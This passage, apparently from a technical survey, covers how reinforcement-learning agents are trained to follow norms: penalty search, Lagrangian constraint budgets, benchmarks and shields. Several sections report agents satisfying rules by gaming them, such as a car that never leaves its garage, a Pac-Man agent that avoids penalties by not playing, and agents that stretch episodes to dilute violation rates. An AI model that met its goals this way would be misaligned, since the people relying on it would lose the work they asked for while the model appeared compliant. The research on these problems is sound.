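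The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the hull. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to each state. For five actions and 20 states, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Each norm's automaton can also multiply the number of states. Even on a small grid, the calculation for the two norms about the market and dangerous areas took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory.

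### The car that stays in the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues raised a more basic objection to strict ranking. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. A strict ranking therefore keeps the car in the garage, even though this means ignoring its passenger and every lower norm that would require it to drive.

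If a trip is worth 10 points and one trip in a million ends in a collision, the car stays at home only if the penalty for a collision exceeds 10 million points. If engineers make the car a thousand times safer, the required penalty rises to 10 billion. The linear program would still set the penalty high enough to keep the car at home, because it is designed to enforce the ranking. The merchant's world avoids this problem because its outcomes are certain, so the merchant can obey most norms without any remaining risk.

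Something similar had already happened in Pac-Man. *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) used a supervisor that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a short time, and Pac-Man can eat them only then. Under a ban on eating ghosts, the agent won 90.7% of its games and ate an average of 0.043 ghosts per game. Most of these violations happened when two scared ghosts closed in from both sides and left Pac-Man with no permitted move.

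The researchers then added rules to keep Pac-Man out of such situations. When the supervisor also banned the cells with power pellets, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When it banned whole regions around the power pellets, Pac-Man won none, because those regions also contained food it needed to win. Reducing the number of ghosts eaten per game from 0.043 to zero therefore lowered the win rate by at least 77 percentage points. Part of this drop occurred because the agent had learned its policy without the bans. When a ban blocked its preferred direction, its second choice was sometimes to stand still until a ghost caught it.

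A strict ranking can also be hard to learn. In a thesis, Schiehl (2023) trained Pac-Man agents with lexicographic methods. In a simplified version of the game, the agents learned not to violate the norms and won most of their games, but they did worse in a more complex version.

### A score that tolerates small violations

As an alternative, Neufeld and colleagues give every trained policy a score and look for the penalties that produce the highest one. The score is

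ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 minus the average number of violations of norm i divided by the largest possible number. It equals 1 if the agent never breaks the norm. The exponent w(i) is the norm's rank, with 1 for the lowest, and two norms may share a rank. The base b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it.

Sherali and Soyster showed in 1983 that a weighted sum of this kind reproduces a strict ranking if b is large enough. Neufeld and colleagues choose a smaller b, so that a large improvement on a lower norm can make up for a slight loss on a higher one.

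Suppose the car's only norm is to avoid collisions, and a trip can include at most one collision. Suppose also that driving earns the full return and leads to a collision on one trip in a thousand.

| Policy | Return term | c | Score, b = 10 | Score, b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Drive | 1 | 0.999 | 10.99 | 1,999 |

Driving scores 1 + 0.999b and staying scores b, so driving scores higher only when b is below 1,000. The designer still has to decide how many collisions a trip is worth, but can now do so by setting a single number, b.

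The result also depends on the largest possible number of violations. If the designer sets this maximum to 100 collisions per run instead of one, the same driving policy has c = 0.99999, and the winner changes only at b = 100,000. So two designers with the same ranking and the same b could reach opposite conclusions about that policy.

Because the score is a weighted sum, it already implies a set of penalties. Apart from discounting, a policy maximises the score exactly when it maximises the return minus a penalty of

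rᵢ = bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × highest possible return ÷ largest possible number of violations

for each violation. A perfect learner could train with these penalties and skip the search. A search is still useful for real learners, which may do better with other values. It would also be necessary for a score of a different form, such as one that rejects every policy above a fixed violation rate.

### Six sets of norms

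The Pac-Man study used a maze of 5 × 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Pac-Man gets 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. It can eat at most four ghosts, two after each power pellet. The highest possible score is 1,795, or 995 without eating ghosts.

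Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six sets:

| Set | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vegan | eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | eat no ghosts, but blue ones are permitted |
| Hungry | eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| Hungry vegan | eat a ghost before 100 points; otherwise eat none |
| Hungry vegetarian | as above, but blue ghosts are permitted |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | as hungry vegan, and stand still for a turn after eating a ghost |

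"Otherwise" in the fourth row describes the intended result. The set itself contains both norms, which conflict, and the norm about eating a ghost early ranks higher. The deadline has to refer to the score before Pac-Man eats the ghost, since a single ghost is worth 200 points.

The agents received 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, together with the states of the norms' automata. They learned with either DQN or PPO. The researchers first tested training lengths of up to 20 million steps with provisional penalties. They then ran 100 search trials with the better algorithm for each set. In each trial, a program chose penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with them, tested each policy on 1,000 games and calculated the score with b = 10. The program used earlier results to choose the next penalties.

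For the vegan set, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost. The implied penalty formula gives 10 × 1,795 ÷ 4, or about 4,490. The difference hardly matters here, because violations and game scores both level off once the penalty is high enough. For the early ghost in the hungry vegan set, the implied penalty is 100 × 1,795 = 179,500, far outside the search range.

The search needs much less memory than the convex hull but takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials with five policies each would take about 2,500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues also tried the search on the merchant's problem. The search found different penalties from the linear program, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

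### What the agents learned

For the final test, the researchers trained 20 new policies for each set and algorithm and had each play 10,000 games. This avoids reporting results that looked good in the search only by luck. They took the penalties from the search with one algorithm, marked with an asterisk, and reused them for the other.

| Set | Learner | No early ghost, % of games | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won, % | Score |
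|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | DQN | 65 | 3.71 (all ghosts) | 84 | 1,490 |
| No norms | PPO | 73 | 3.64 (all ghosts) | 85 | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN* | – | 0.009 | 93 | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89 | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN* | – | 0.053 | 90 | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88 | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12 | – | 82 | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO* | 5.6 | – | 83 | 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 41 | 0.09 | 18 | 44 |
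| Hungry vegan | PPO* | 3.6 | 1.03 | 82 | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN* | 17 | 0.21 | 89 | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 4.8 | 0.40 | 86 | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | DQN | 12 | 0.86 | 77 | 856 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | PPO* | 3.3 | 1.10 | 90 | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm, DQN went from eating 3.7 ghosts per game to eating fewer than one per hundred games. Its score fell by 621 points, but the ghosts it no longer ate had been worth about 740, so it gained about 120 points in the rest of the game. About 90 of those came from winning 9 percentage points more often, since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss. Chasing ghosts is risky because they can recover before Pac-Man reaches them.

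The permission to eat blue ghosts worked well with DQN, which ate 1.9 of a possible two per game. PPO ate only 0.7, fewer than it did without any norms. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. PPO had a lower violation rate than DQN for this set of norms but scored about 250 points less.

No policy can follow every rule in the hungry vegan set unless the game ends before Pac-Man reaches 100 points. The intended behaviour is to eat one ghost early and then eat no more. PPO did this in most games. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost but missed the deadline.

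DQN won only 18% of its games. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and missed the deadline in 41%, so in about half it did neither. By the norm's definition, this is possible only if the score never reached 100. Pac-Man must have died early or stayed away from the food, avoiding both penalties by not playing properly, like the car in the garage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the penalties came from a search with PPO. But DQN also reused PPO's penalties under the third norm, and there it won 77% of its games.

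Adding a norm helped both algorithms, which is odd because having to stand still after a meal gives Pac-Man no new way to win. The improvement must come from different penalties or from chance differences in training. The search can also miss good penalties. When Neufeld and colleagues tested alternative penalties for the hungry vegetarian set, DQN's missed deadlines fell from 17% to 8% of games and the forbidden ghosts it ate fell from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, while its score dropped by about 40 points. With b = 10, these changes raise ζ from about 92 to 103.

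The researchers also rescored their search trials for the hungry vegetarian set with other values of b and found that the best penalties change at b = 6.92, 11.5 and 61. A higher b slightly reduced the number of missed deadlines but led Pac-Man to eat many more forbidden ghosts. Even b = 10 is close to a strict ranking in some respects. In the hungry vegan set, the penalty in ζ is 100 points for a missed deadline and only 2.5 for each eaten ghost, so one missed deadline counts as much as 40 ghosts.

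### Learning from the screen

In a second set of experiments, DQN received images of the game instead of the 83 features. The researchers converted the images to greyscale, shrank them, and combined two consecutive frames so that the network could detect motion. The automaton states still came from correct labels, so the experiments did not test whether a monitor can recognise violations in images.

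The agents learned the single norms. Under the vegan norm, they ate 0.0009 ghosts per game and won 88% of games, about as well as with features. Under the vegetarian norm, they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, twice as many as DQN with features. Scared ghosts turn pale blue or pale orange, which are hard to tell apart. Under the hungry norm, they missed the deadline in 14% of games and won only 65%. Results varied widely between training runs, and in the best trial they missed the deadline in 7% of games and won 86%.

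Training didn't produce good policies for the three sets that combine the hungry norm with a ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delayed penalty. The vegan penalty follows immediately when Pac-Man eats a ghost, but the hungry penalty for not eating one comes only at 100 points, after many moves that had nothing to do with the failure. The agent therefore learns quickly to avoid ghosts but has trouble learning to eat one. The researchers suggest potential-based shaping as a remedy, but they haven't tested it and expect it would need adapting to normative bolts.

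### Other methods and other mazes

Two earlier methods use a logic-based planner. Policy fixes, from Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, replan the next few moves of an agent that has already finished training. *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, by Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), builds such corrections into the training itself. Neufeld and colleagues compare their own results with figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported for both:

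| Method | Vegan: forbidden ghosts | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Normative bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolt does clearly better on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, DQN has a higher score than OFTEN-DEEPRL but more violations, and PPO has slightly fewer violations but a much lower score. The bolt's agents also trained on more game steps. The planners take longer per step and, unlike the bolt, need a model of the game. But a policy fix can enforce a norm that appears after training, while a bolt requires retraining the agent.

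Older results for the vegan norm come from larger mazes:

| Method | Maze | Ghosts per game | Score | Games tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from demonstrations (2018) | 97 pellets, 2 power pellets | 0.03 | 1,269 | 100 |
| Supervisor (2022) | larger than 5 × 18, 2 ghosts | 0.02 or 0.043 | 1,217 or 1,210 | 1,000 each |
| Policy fixes (2025) | 20 × 11 cells, 2 ghosts | 0.02 | 1,257 | 1,000 |
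| Policy fixes (2025) | 28 × 27 cells, 4 ghosts | 0.03 | 2,212 | 1,000 |

The first row comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in 2019 as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. The agent watched 100 games by a demonstrator that avoided ghosts, inferred a reward that would explain this behaviour, and trained on that reward, without ever being given the rule. The demonstrator was another agent, which took 3% of its actions at random to imitate human error. It had been trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, so the result also depends on a penalty, though the learner had to infer it.

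Noothigattu and colleagues then let a second program choose at each step between this agent's policy and one that only maximised the score. A weight λ between 0 and 1 set the importance of the rule. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. As in the rubbish example, a small change in a weight can switch the agent to a different policy. At moderate weights, the second program played for points until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, then used the policy that avoided eating ghosts until the ghosts recovered.

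The violation rates in the older studies are close together and come from small samples. A rate of 0.03 in 100 games means three ghosts eaten. The bolt's rates of 0.009 and 0.005 are far more precise because each comes from 200,000 games. The training budgets differ even more. The supervisor's agents trained on 250 games, while the bolt's vegan agents trained for 2.5 million steps with DQN and 5 million with PPO.

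Raw scores can't be compared across mazes either, because larger mazes contain more food. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent reached 93% of the highest score possible without eating ghosts, which was 1,370 in their maze. The bolt's DQN agent reached 87% of its own maximum of 995. But a small maze also gives Pac-Man less room to avoid ghosts. With policy fixes, agents ate about 0.02 ghosts per game in the 20 × 11 maze and 0.19 in Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' test, though the underlying agents also differed.

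## Constraints with a budget for violations

If a designer fixes the penalty for breaking a rule, they find out after training how often the agent breaks it. A designer can instead specify how often the agent may break the rule and let the learning algorithm find the penalty. Eitan Altman set out the theory of such constrained problems in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

### The multiplier as a moving penalty

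A constrained problem adds a cost C(s, a) to every step, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) its expected total cost per run. With a budget d, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Each further rule can have its own cost and budget. Most algorithms combine the return and the cost in one function, the Lagrangian:

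L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. It can be treated as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within budget.

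For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent can train with any ordinary algorithm on the reward R − λC. The multiplier then takes a step in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. So λ is a penalty per violation that rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation".

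### One fast run for every three safe ones

Suppose a fast policy returns 10 and breaks the rule once in every run, a safe policy returns 6 and never breaks it, and the budget is 0.25 violations per run. An agent that uses the fast policy in a fraction p of its runs averages a return of 6 + 4p and p violations per run. The best choice within the budget is p = 0.25, or one fast run for every three safe ones, with an average return of 7.

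| λ | L for the fast policy, 10 − 0.75λ | L for the safe policy, 6 + 0.25λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Both policies are worth 7 at λ = 4. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.04.

No fixed penalty per violation makes the agent prefer this mixture. If the penalty is below 4, the agent should always be fast, and if it is above 4, the agent should always be safe. At exactly 4, both policies and every mixture of them score 6, so the agent has no reason to choose this one. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a constrained problem may require a randomised policy.

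A fixed penalty does work if it applies only to the part of the average cost above the budget. With a weight of 5, always being fast is worth 10 − 5 × 0.75 = 6.25, always being safe is worth 6, and the one-to-three mixture is worth 7. The mixture is best for any weight above the multiplier. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) states a theorem of this kind for a smoother penalty, which also rewards the agent slightly for staying below the budget. In this example, that reward shifts the optimum. With a weight of 5 and the penalty curve's parameter set to 1, the agent does best by being fast in about 3% of runs, for a return of 6.11, so the theorem doesn't hold here as stated.

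The multiplier's updates don't settle on the mixture either. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1.2, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ before each update. The agent is fast for five rounds, and λ rises by 0.9 a round to 4.5. The agent then switches to the safe policy for two rounds, and λ falls by 0.3 a round to 3.9. After that, the agent repeats a cycle of one fast round and three safe ones. It meets the budget exactly on average over each cycle, but whenever the designer stops training, the agent is either always fast or always safe.

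Deep learning agents change their policies gradually, which can dampen the swings. But in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that oscillation and overshoot still led agents to break constraints during training. Because the basic update responds only to the excess cost that has built up so far, they added terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in thermostats and cruise control.

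### Average runs, single runs and training runs

The best mixture stays within its budget even though one run in four breaks the rule. A limit on every run would rule out the fast policy and leave a return of 6. A limit that also covered training would be harder to meet, because the learner above used the fast policy for five rounds before λ passed 4. To comply from the start, it would need to have the safe policy before its first run.

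A limit on the average number of violations can have odd results. Consider the self-driving car that stays in the garage under a strict ranking. Suppose it has a collision on one trip in a thousand, and the budget is one collision per 10,000 planned trips. If the car can only drive or stay at home, the optimal policy is to make one in ten of the planned trips. This meets the budget without making any of the drives safer.

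An average can also hide a few very bad runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car that has to reach goals and avoid hazards. With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an early deep learning method, the average cost per run during training was 16.75, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 53 or more. The Sauté method adds the unspent budget to the agent's state, so the agent can detect when it has run out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of runs had zero cost. Its task score was only slightly lower than CPO's (2.81 against 2.91).

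### Turning a rule into a rate

If the cost is 1 on every step where some event occurs, the expected cost is the expected number of such steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives a rate, so the designer can write the budget as a percentage. (With discounting, the divisor is 1 + γ + … + γᵀ.) Roy, Girgis and their colleagues developed this approach at the games company Ubisoft, for characters that players would meet. In one Ubisoft example, a character learned to cross a map but kept jumping for no reason. A limit of 10% would let it jump where it has to. To require a behaviour, the designer assigns the cost to steps where it is absent, so "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes a cost for not looking, with a budget of 10%.

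An agent can meet a limit on the rate of an action by lengthening the episode, without taking the action fewer times. For example, a character that jumps 20 times in 100 steps can meet a 10% limit by spending another 100 steps without jumping.

Roy and colleagues first tested how hard it is to find fixed penalties for such requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

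| Requirements | Agents trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | none met all three and did the task well |

A finer grid might have found more, but the number of agents to train grows sevenfold with every rule.

With five constraints, an agent trained with ordinary multipliers became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal. The multiplier of an unmet constraint keeps growing, and large multipliers make the policy updates erratic. Roy and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights of the task and the constraints so that they always add up to 1. Unmet constraints can then take nearly all the weight away from the task, so they made success at the task a constraint too, and its weight rises whenever the agent does badly at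 it. With this change the agent learned the task within all five limits, and the same settings worked in a larger 3D world with rough terrain, buildings and jump pads.

According to Ubisoft, an event cost requires only that the designer can detect the behaviour. That behaviour can be a change of state in a rule's automaton, so a constraint can also cover a rule about behaviour over time. For the rule "do not open the door until you have knocked", the monitor issues a cost of 1 when the automaton enters *broken*, and the agent observes the automaton's state. The automaton enters *broken* at most once per run, so the expected cost (without discounting) is the probability that a run contains a violation. A budget of 0.01 allows violations in one run in a hundred, but opening the door again without knocking in the same run adds no cost. If the automaton resets after each violation, as in the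 normative restraining bolt, the budget limits the expected number of violations per run.

If a robot must bring water before a guest leaves, the designer may want to limit the share of requests it misses. A cost of 0.95 for each missed request and −0.05 for each one served, with a budget of zero, allows the robot to miss up to one in twenty.

### What replaced constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017 and brought constraints into deep reinforcement learning. Each update picks the best policy close to the current one whose estimated cost fits the budget. If none exists, the update only reduces the cost. Hazra and colleagues criticise CPO for its heavy computation and for approximation errors that reduce its performance. Methods with multipliers are easier to add to an existing algorithm, and *Safe Planning and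 Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominant among methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison, which leaves out CPO. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Each run had a cost budget of 25, and violations such as touching hazards or exceeding a speed limit counted toward it. Every agent trained for 500 million steps, and each result is an average over ten agents.

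| Method | Treatment of the cost | Within budget, % of 24 settings | Best reward within budget, settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12 | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50 | 1 |
| PPOLag | adjusts a multiplier | 96 | 2 |
| PPOPID | multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' extra terms | 79 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | adds the unspent budget to the state | 25 | 1 |
| P3O | charges for cost above the budget | 71 | 8 |
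| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 83 | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58 | 3 |

The percentages exaggerate some differences. PPOPID exceeded the budget in five settings, but its cost never rose above 26.5. PPOSauté exceeded it by far more, with a cost of 94 on the easiest version of a navigation task. One change to its configuration cut that cost to 0.2 but also cut the reward from 34.6 to −0.6.

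An agent can also stay within budget by achieving nothing. In the hardest version of one task, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting down four of its feet. PPOLag earned a reward of 0.0 there and counts as safe. The rule alone doesn't explain PPOLag's low rewards. On the hardest navigation task, it earned 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 within the same budget. P3O even did better than PPO, which ignored costs and earned 25.7. Tuning also affects reward. On an easy block-pushing task, a smaller limit on PPO's policy updates raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81 at about the same cost.

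The final scores also leave out violations during training. On a humanoid walking task with a speed limit, P3O's final policy was within budget, but over all of training its cost exceeded the budget by more than 25 per run on average. PPOPID was designed to reduce overshoot, and it overshot the budget by less than PPOLag on every task where either did.

### Health kits, poison and lava

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), an earlier benchmark, uses the engine of the first-person shooter Doom. The agent sees only what a player would see. In one of the six tasks, Remedy Rush, it collects health items and should avoid poison. The hardest level has fewer health items, more poison and periods of darkness.

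| Player | Easiest level: reward | Easiest level: poison items | Hardest level: reward | Hardest level: poison items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores poison | 50.8 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| PPOCost, fixed penalty of 1 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPOLag | 36.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| PPOPID | 38.2 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Human | 51.0 | 5.7 | 36.9 | 4.2 |

The fixed penalty was a reasonable compromise on the easiest level, but on the hardest one it made the agent stop collecting anything. PPOPID adjusted its penalty and took about five poison items per run on both levels. It still earned far less than the human on the hardest level, partly because it never learned to look for the night-vision goggles first. The human scores come from only ten runs per level. Training the agent on the easier levels first nearly tripled its reward on the hardest one, from 6.7 to 18.8, with the same total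 training.

Other versions of these tasks allow no violations. Any breach ends the run or wipes out the agent's progress, so an exploring agent is punished before it can learn what careful play would earn. PPOLag earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, where the agent must climb down into a cave without a damaging fall, it scored 194 against 38 for PPO. The rule helped with this task, since PPO jumped and its run ended.

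### Costs that look too low

Agents sometimes violate constraints during training because they underestimate costs. To reduce cost, an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If two actions both cost 10 and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and averages 9.

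In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 actual runs and found that both CPO and PPOPID consistently underestimated the cost. An underestimate can also make the penalty too low if the multiplier is updated using the estimated cost, as in the basic update in *SGPC* (2026).

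Gao and colleagues' method stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them. In eight robot tasks with a budget of 25, it reduced violations during training and achieved similar or better returns in most cases. Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

### Budgets of zero

With a budget of zero, a limit on the average cost is also a limit on every run, since costs can't be negative and any chance of a violation would raise the average above zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that this is the right target when a violation would be catastrophic, and explains why the usual methods struggle with it. The multiplier can only rise, because the agent is never under budget. If it starts low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down.

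CPO has a different problem. It can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a robot can enter a workshop, where it can either do a useful job or touch a dangerous saw. As long as there is some chance that it will touch the saw, entering less often reduces the expected cost. CPO's updates only try to reduce this cost, so the robot never learns to enter more often than it did at the start, even though it could enter safely by leaving the saw alone. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction, usually 75%, of the largest possible cost reduction. The rest of the update can increase the reward or teach the robot to avoid the saw.

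Wagner and colleagues tested this on *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of robot tasks, and gave every other method a budget of zero. "Safe reward" is the average return when every run with a violation counts as 0.

| Method | Circling: runs without violation, % | Circling: safe reward | Navigation: runs without violation, % | Navigation: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99 | 7.5 | 68 | 1.6 |
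| PPO with a multiplier | 86 | 7.5 | 47 | 1.3 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 81 | 11 | 79 | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99 | 0.96 | 86 | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 96 | 8.1 | 34 | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO offers a good compromise in both tasks, but about a third of its navigation runs still contain a violation. CPO has a lower rate but earns a negative reward. These rates were measured after training in a simulator, where Wagner and colleagues assume that violations do no harm. They recommend adding safeguards that operate while the agent is deployed in the real world.

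## Monitors that block or replace actions

Penalties and budgets influence what an agent learns, but the agent can still choose any action. A shield is a monitor that blocks an action if it would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable. Engineers had already designed shields for other kinds of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

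### Computing a shield

The designer supplies an automaton for the rule and a model of the world. The model can be rough and needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything the world might do that matters for the rule. A program combines the two into a game in which, at every step, the world moves and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can win whatever the world does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game inside this region.

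*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. In a small version of this case, the car drives from A to a customer at D on a grid of one-way streets. It must not stop, drive the wrong way or enter the private road east of B. The street from B to D has a barrier, which the car can see only once it reaches B.

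| Position | Lawful moves |
|---|---|
| A (start) | east to B, south to C |
| B, barrier up | south to D |
| B, barrier down | none |
| C | east to D |
| D (customer) | trip ends |

The program works backwards:

1. It starts with all positions in which the car has broken no rule.
2. It removes every position where the world could leave the car without a lawful move that stays in the set. This removes B, because the barrier may be down.
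3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. A stays in the set, because the car can go south to C.

The winning region is A, C and D, so the shield removes "east" at A. Driving to B breaks no rule, but the shield has to act one move before the violation because B may offer no lawful way out. In symbols, if the game is in position g and the current labels are ℓ, the permitted actions are

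{a : δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next position and W is the winning region. A position g combines the state of the rule's automaton with the state of the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. A controller that opens or closes the inlet valve must leave it that way for three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, so opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Up to 1 litre per second can flow out, so the shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. The game for this tank has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second.

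Because the model contains no probabilities, the shield blocks the route through B whether the barrier is down every other day or once a year. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some possible world that fits its model and the observations so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A more detailed model can reduce the blocking. If the model specified that the barrier is always up before noon, the shield could allow the route through B in the morning.

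### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacing actions also works with an agent that has finished training and doesn't take the shield into account. The agent can keep more control by submitting a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems also converge with a shield, provided that the learner sees the shield's state. The learner needs this because the permitted actions may depend on history, such as how long ago a valve opened. If the shield has to pick an action that isn't on the agent's list, it must also pick consistently, or the learning problem would keep changing.

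Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents broke no rules and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded agent trained with large penalties never reached the highest reward, while a shielded one did.

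Shielded agents often learned faster, but in the grid worlds part of this gain may come from extra updates. After each correction, the learner updated its estimates for two to four actions instead of one. The shields also had very good information in these tests. The grid-world models were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level and depth from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

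### What the guarantee depends on

The argument that a shielded agent never breaks the rule has four steps:

1. The model includes everything the world can do.
2. The labels are correct.
3. The starting position is in the winning region, so a lawful action will always exist if the agent keeps to that region.
4. The shield lets through only actions that keep the agent in the winning region.

The conclusion holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm. The fourth premise is true by construction, but the other three can fail.

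Suppose the designer's model leaves out the barrier. The shield then lets the car drive to B, where it may find the barrier down, which is impossible according to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. From then on, the shield permits every action, including entering the private road. A designer who wants protection in this case has to add a separate fallback.

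A shield with a perfect model can still fail if its labels are wrong. For example, if the tank's gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield lets the valve open when the tank actually holds 98 litres, and the tank can be full one second later.

The third premise fails when the agent can fulfil one duty only by breaking another. Suppose a care robot must never enter a bedroom, but must bring a patient medicine within ten minutes of a request. If the patient may ask for it from bed at any time, the robot can't guarantee from the start that it will keep both rules, so no shield exists. The designer finds this out before training and can then add an exception for delivering medicine, or use a monitor that chooses the lesser violation.

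Shields also require rules whose violations can be detected after a finite number of steps. "Bring the water within ten minutes" is such a rule, but "bring the water at some point" is not if the run has no fixed end, because the agent could still bring it later. To enforce a deadline, the shield needs a model that gives an upper limit on how long the trip can take.

### Writing the restrictions by hand

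Pure-past action masking, which Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues presented in 2024, does without a model of the world. The designer gives an action a formula about the past, and the monitor permits the action only while the formula is true. For a robot that must knock before each opening of a door, the condition for "open" is that it has knocked since the last opening. The monitor can store this as a single true-or-false value m and update it after every step:

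m ← knock ∨ (m ∧ ¬open).

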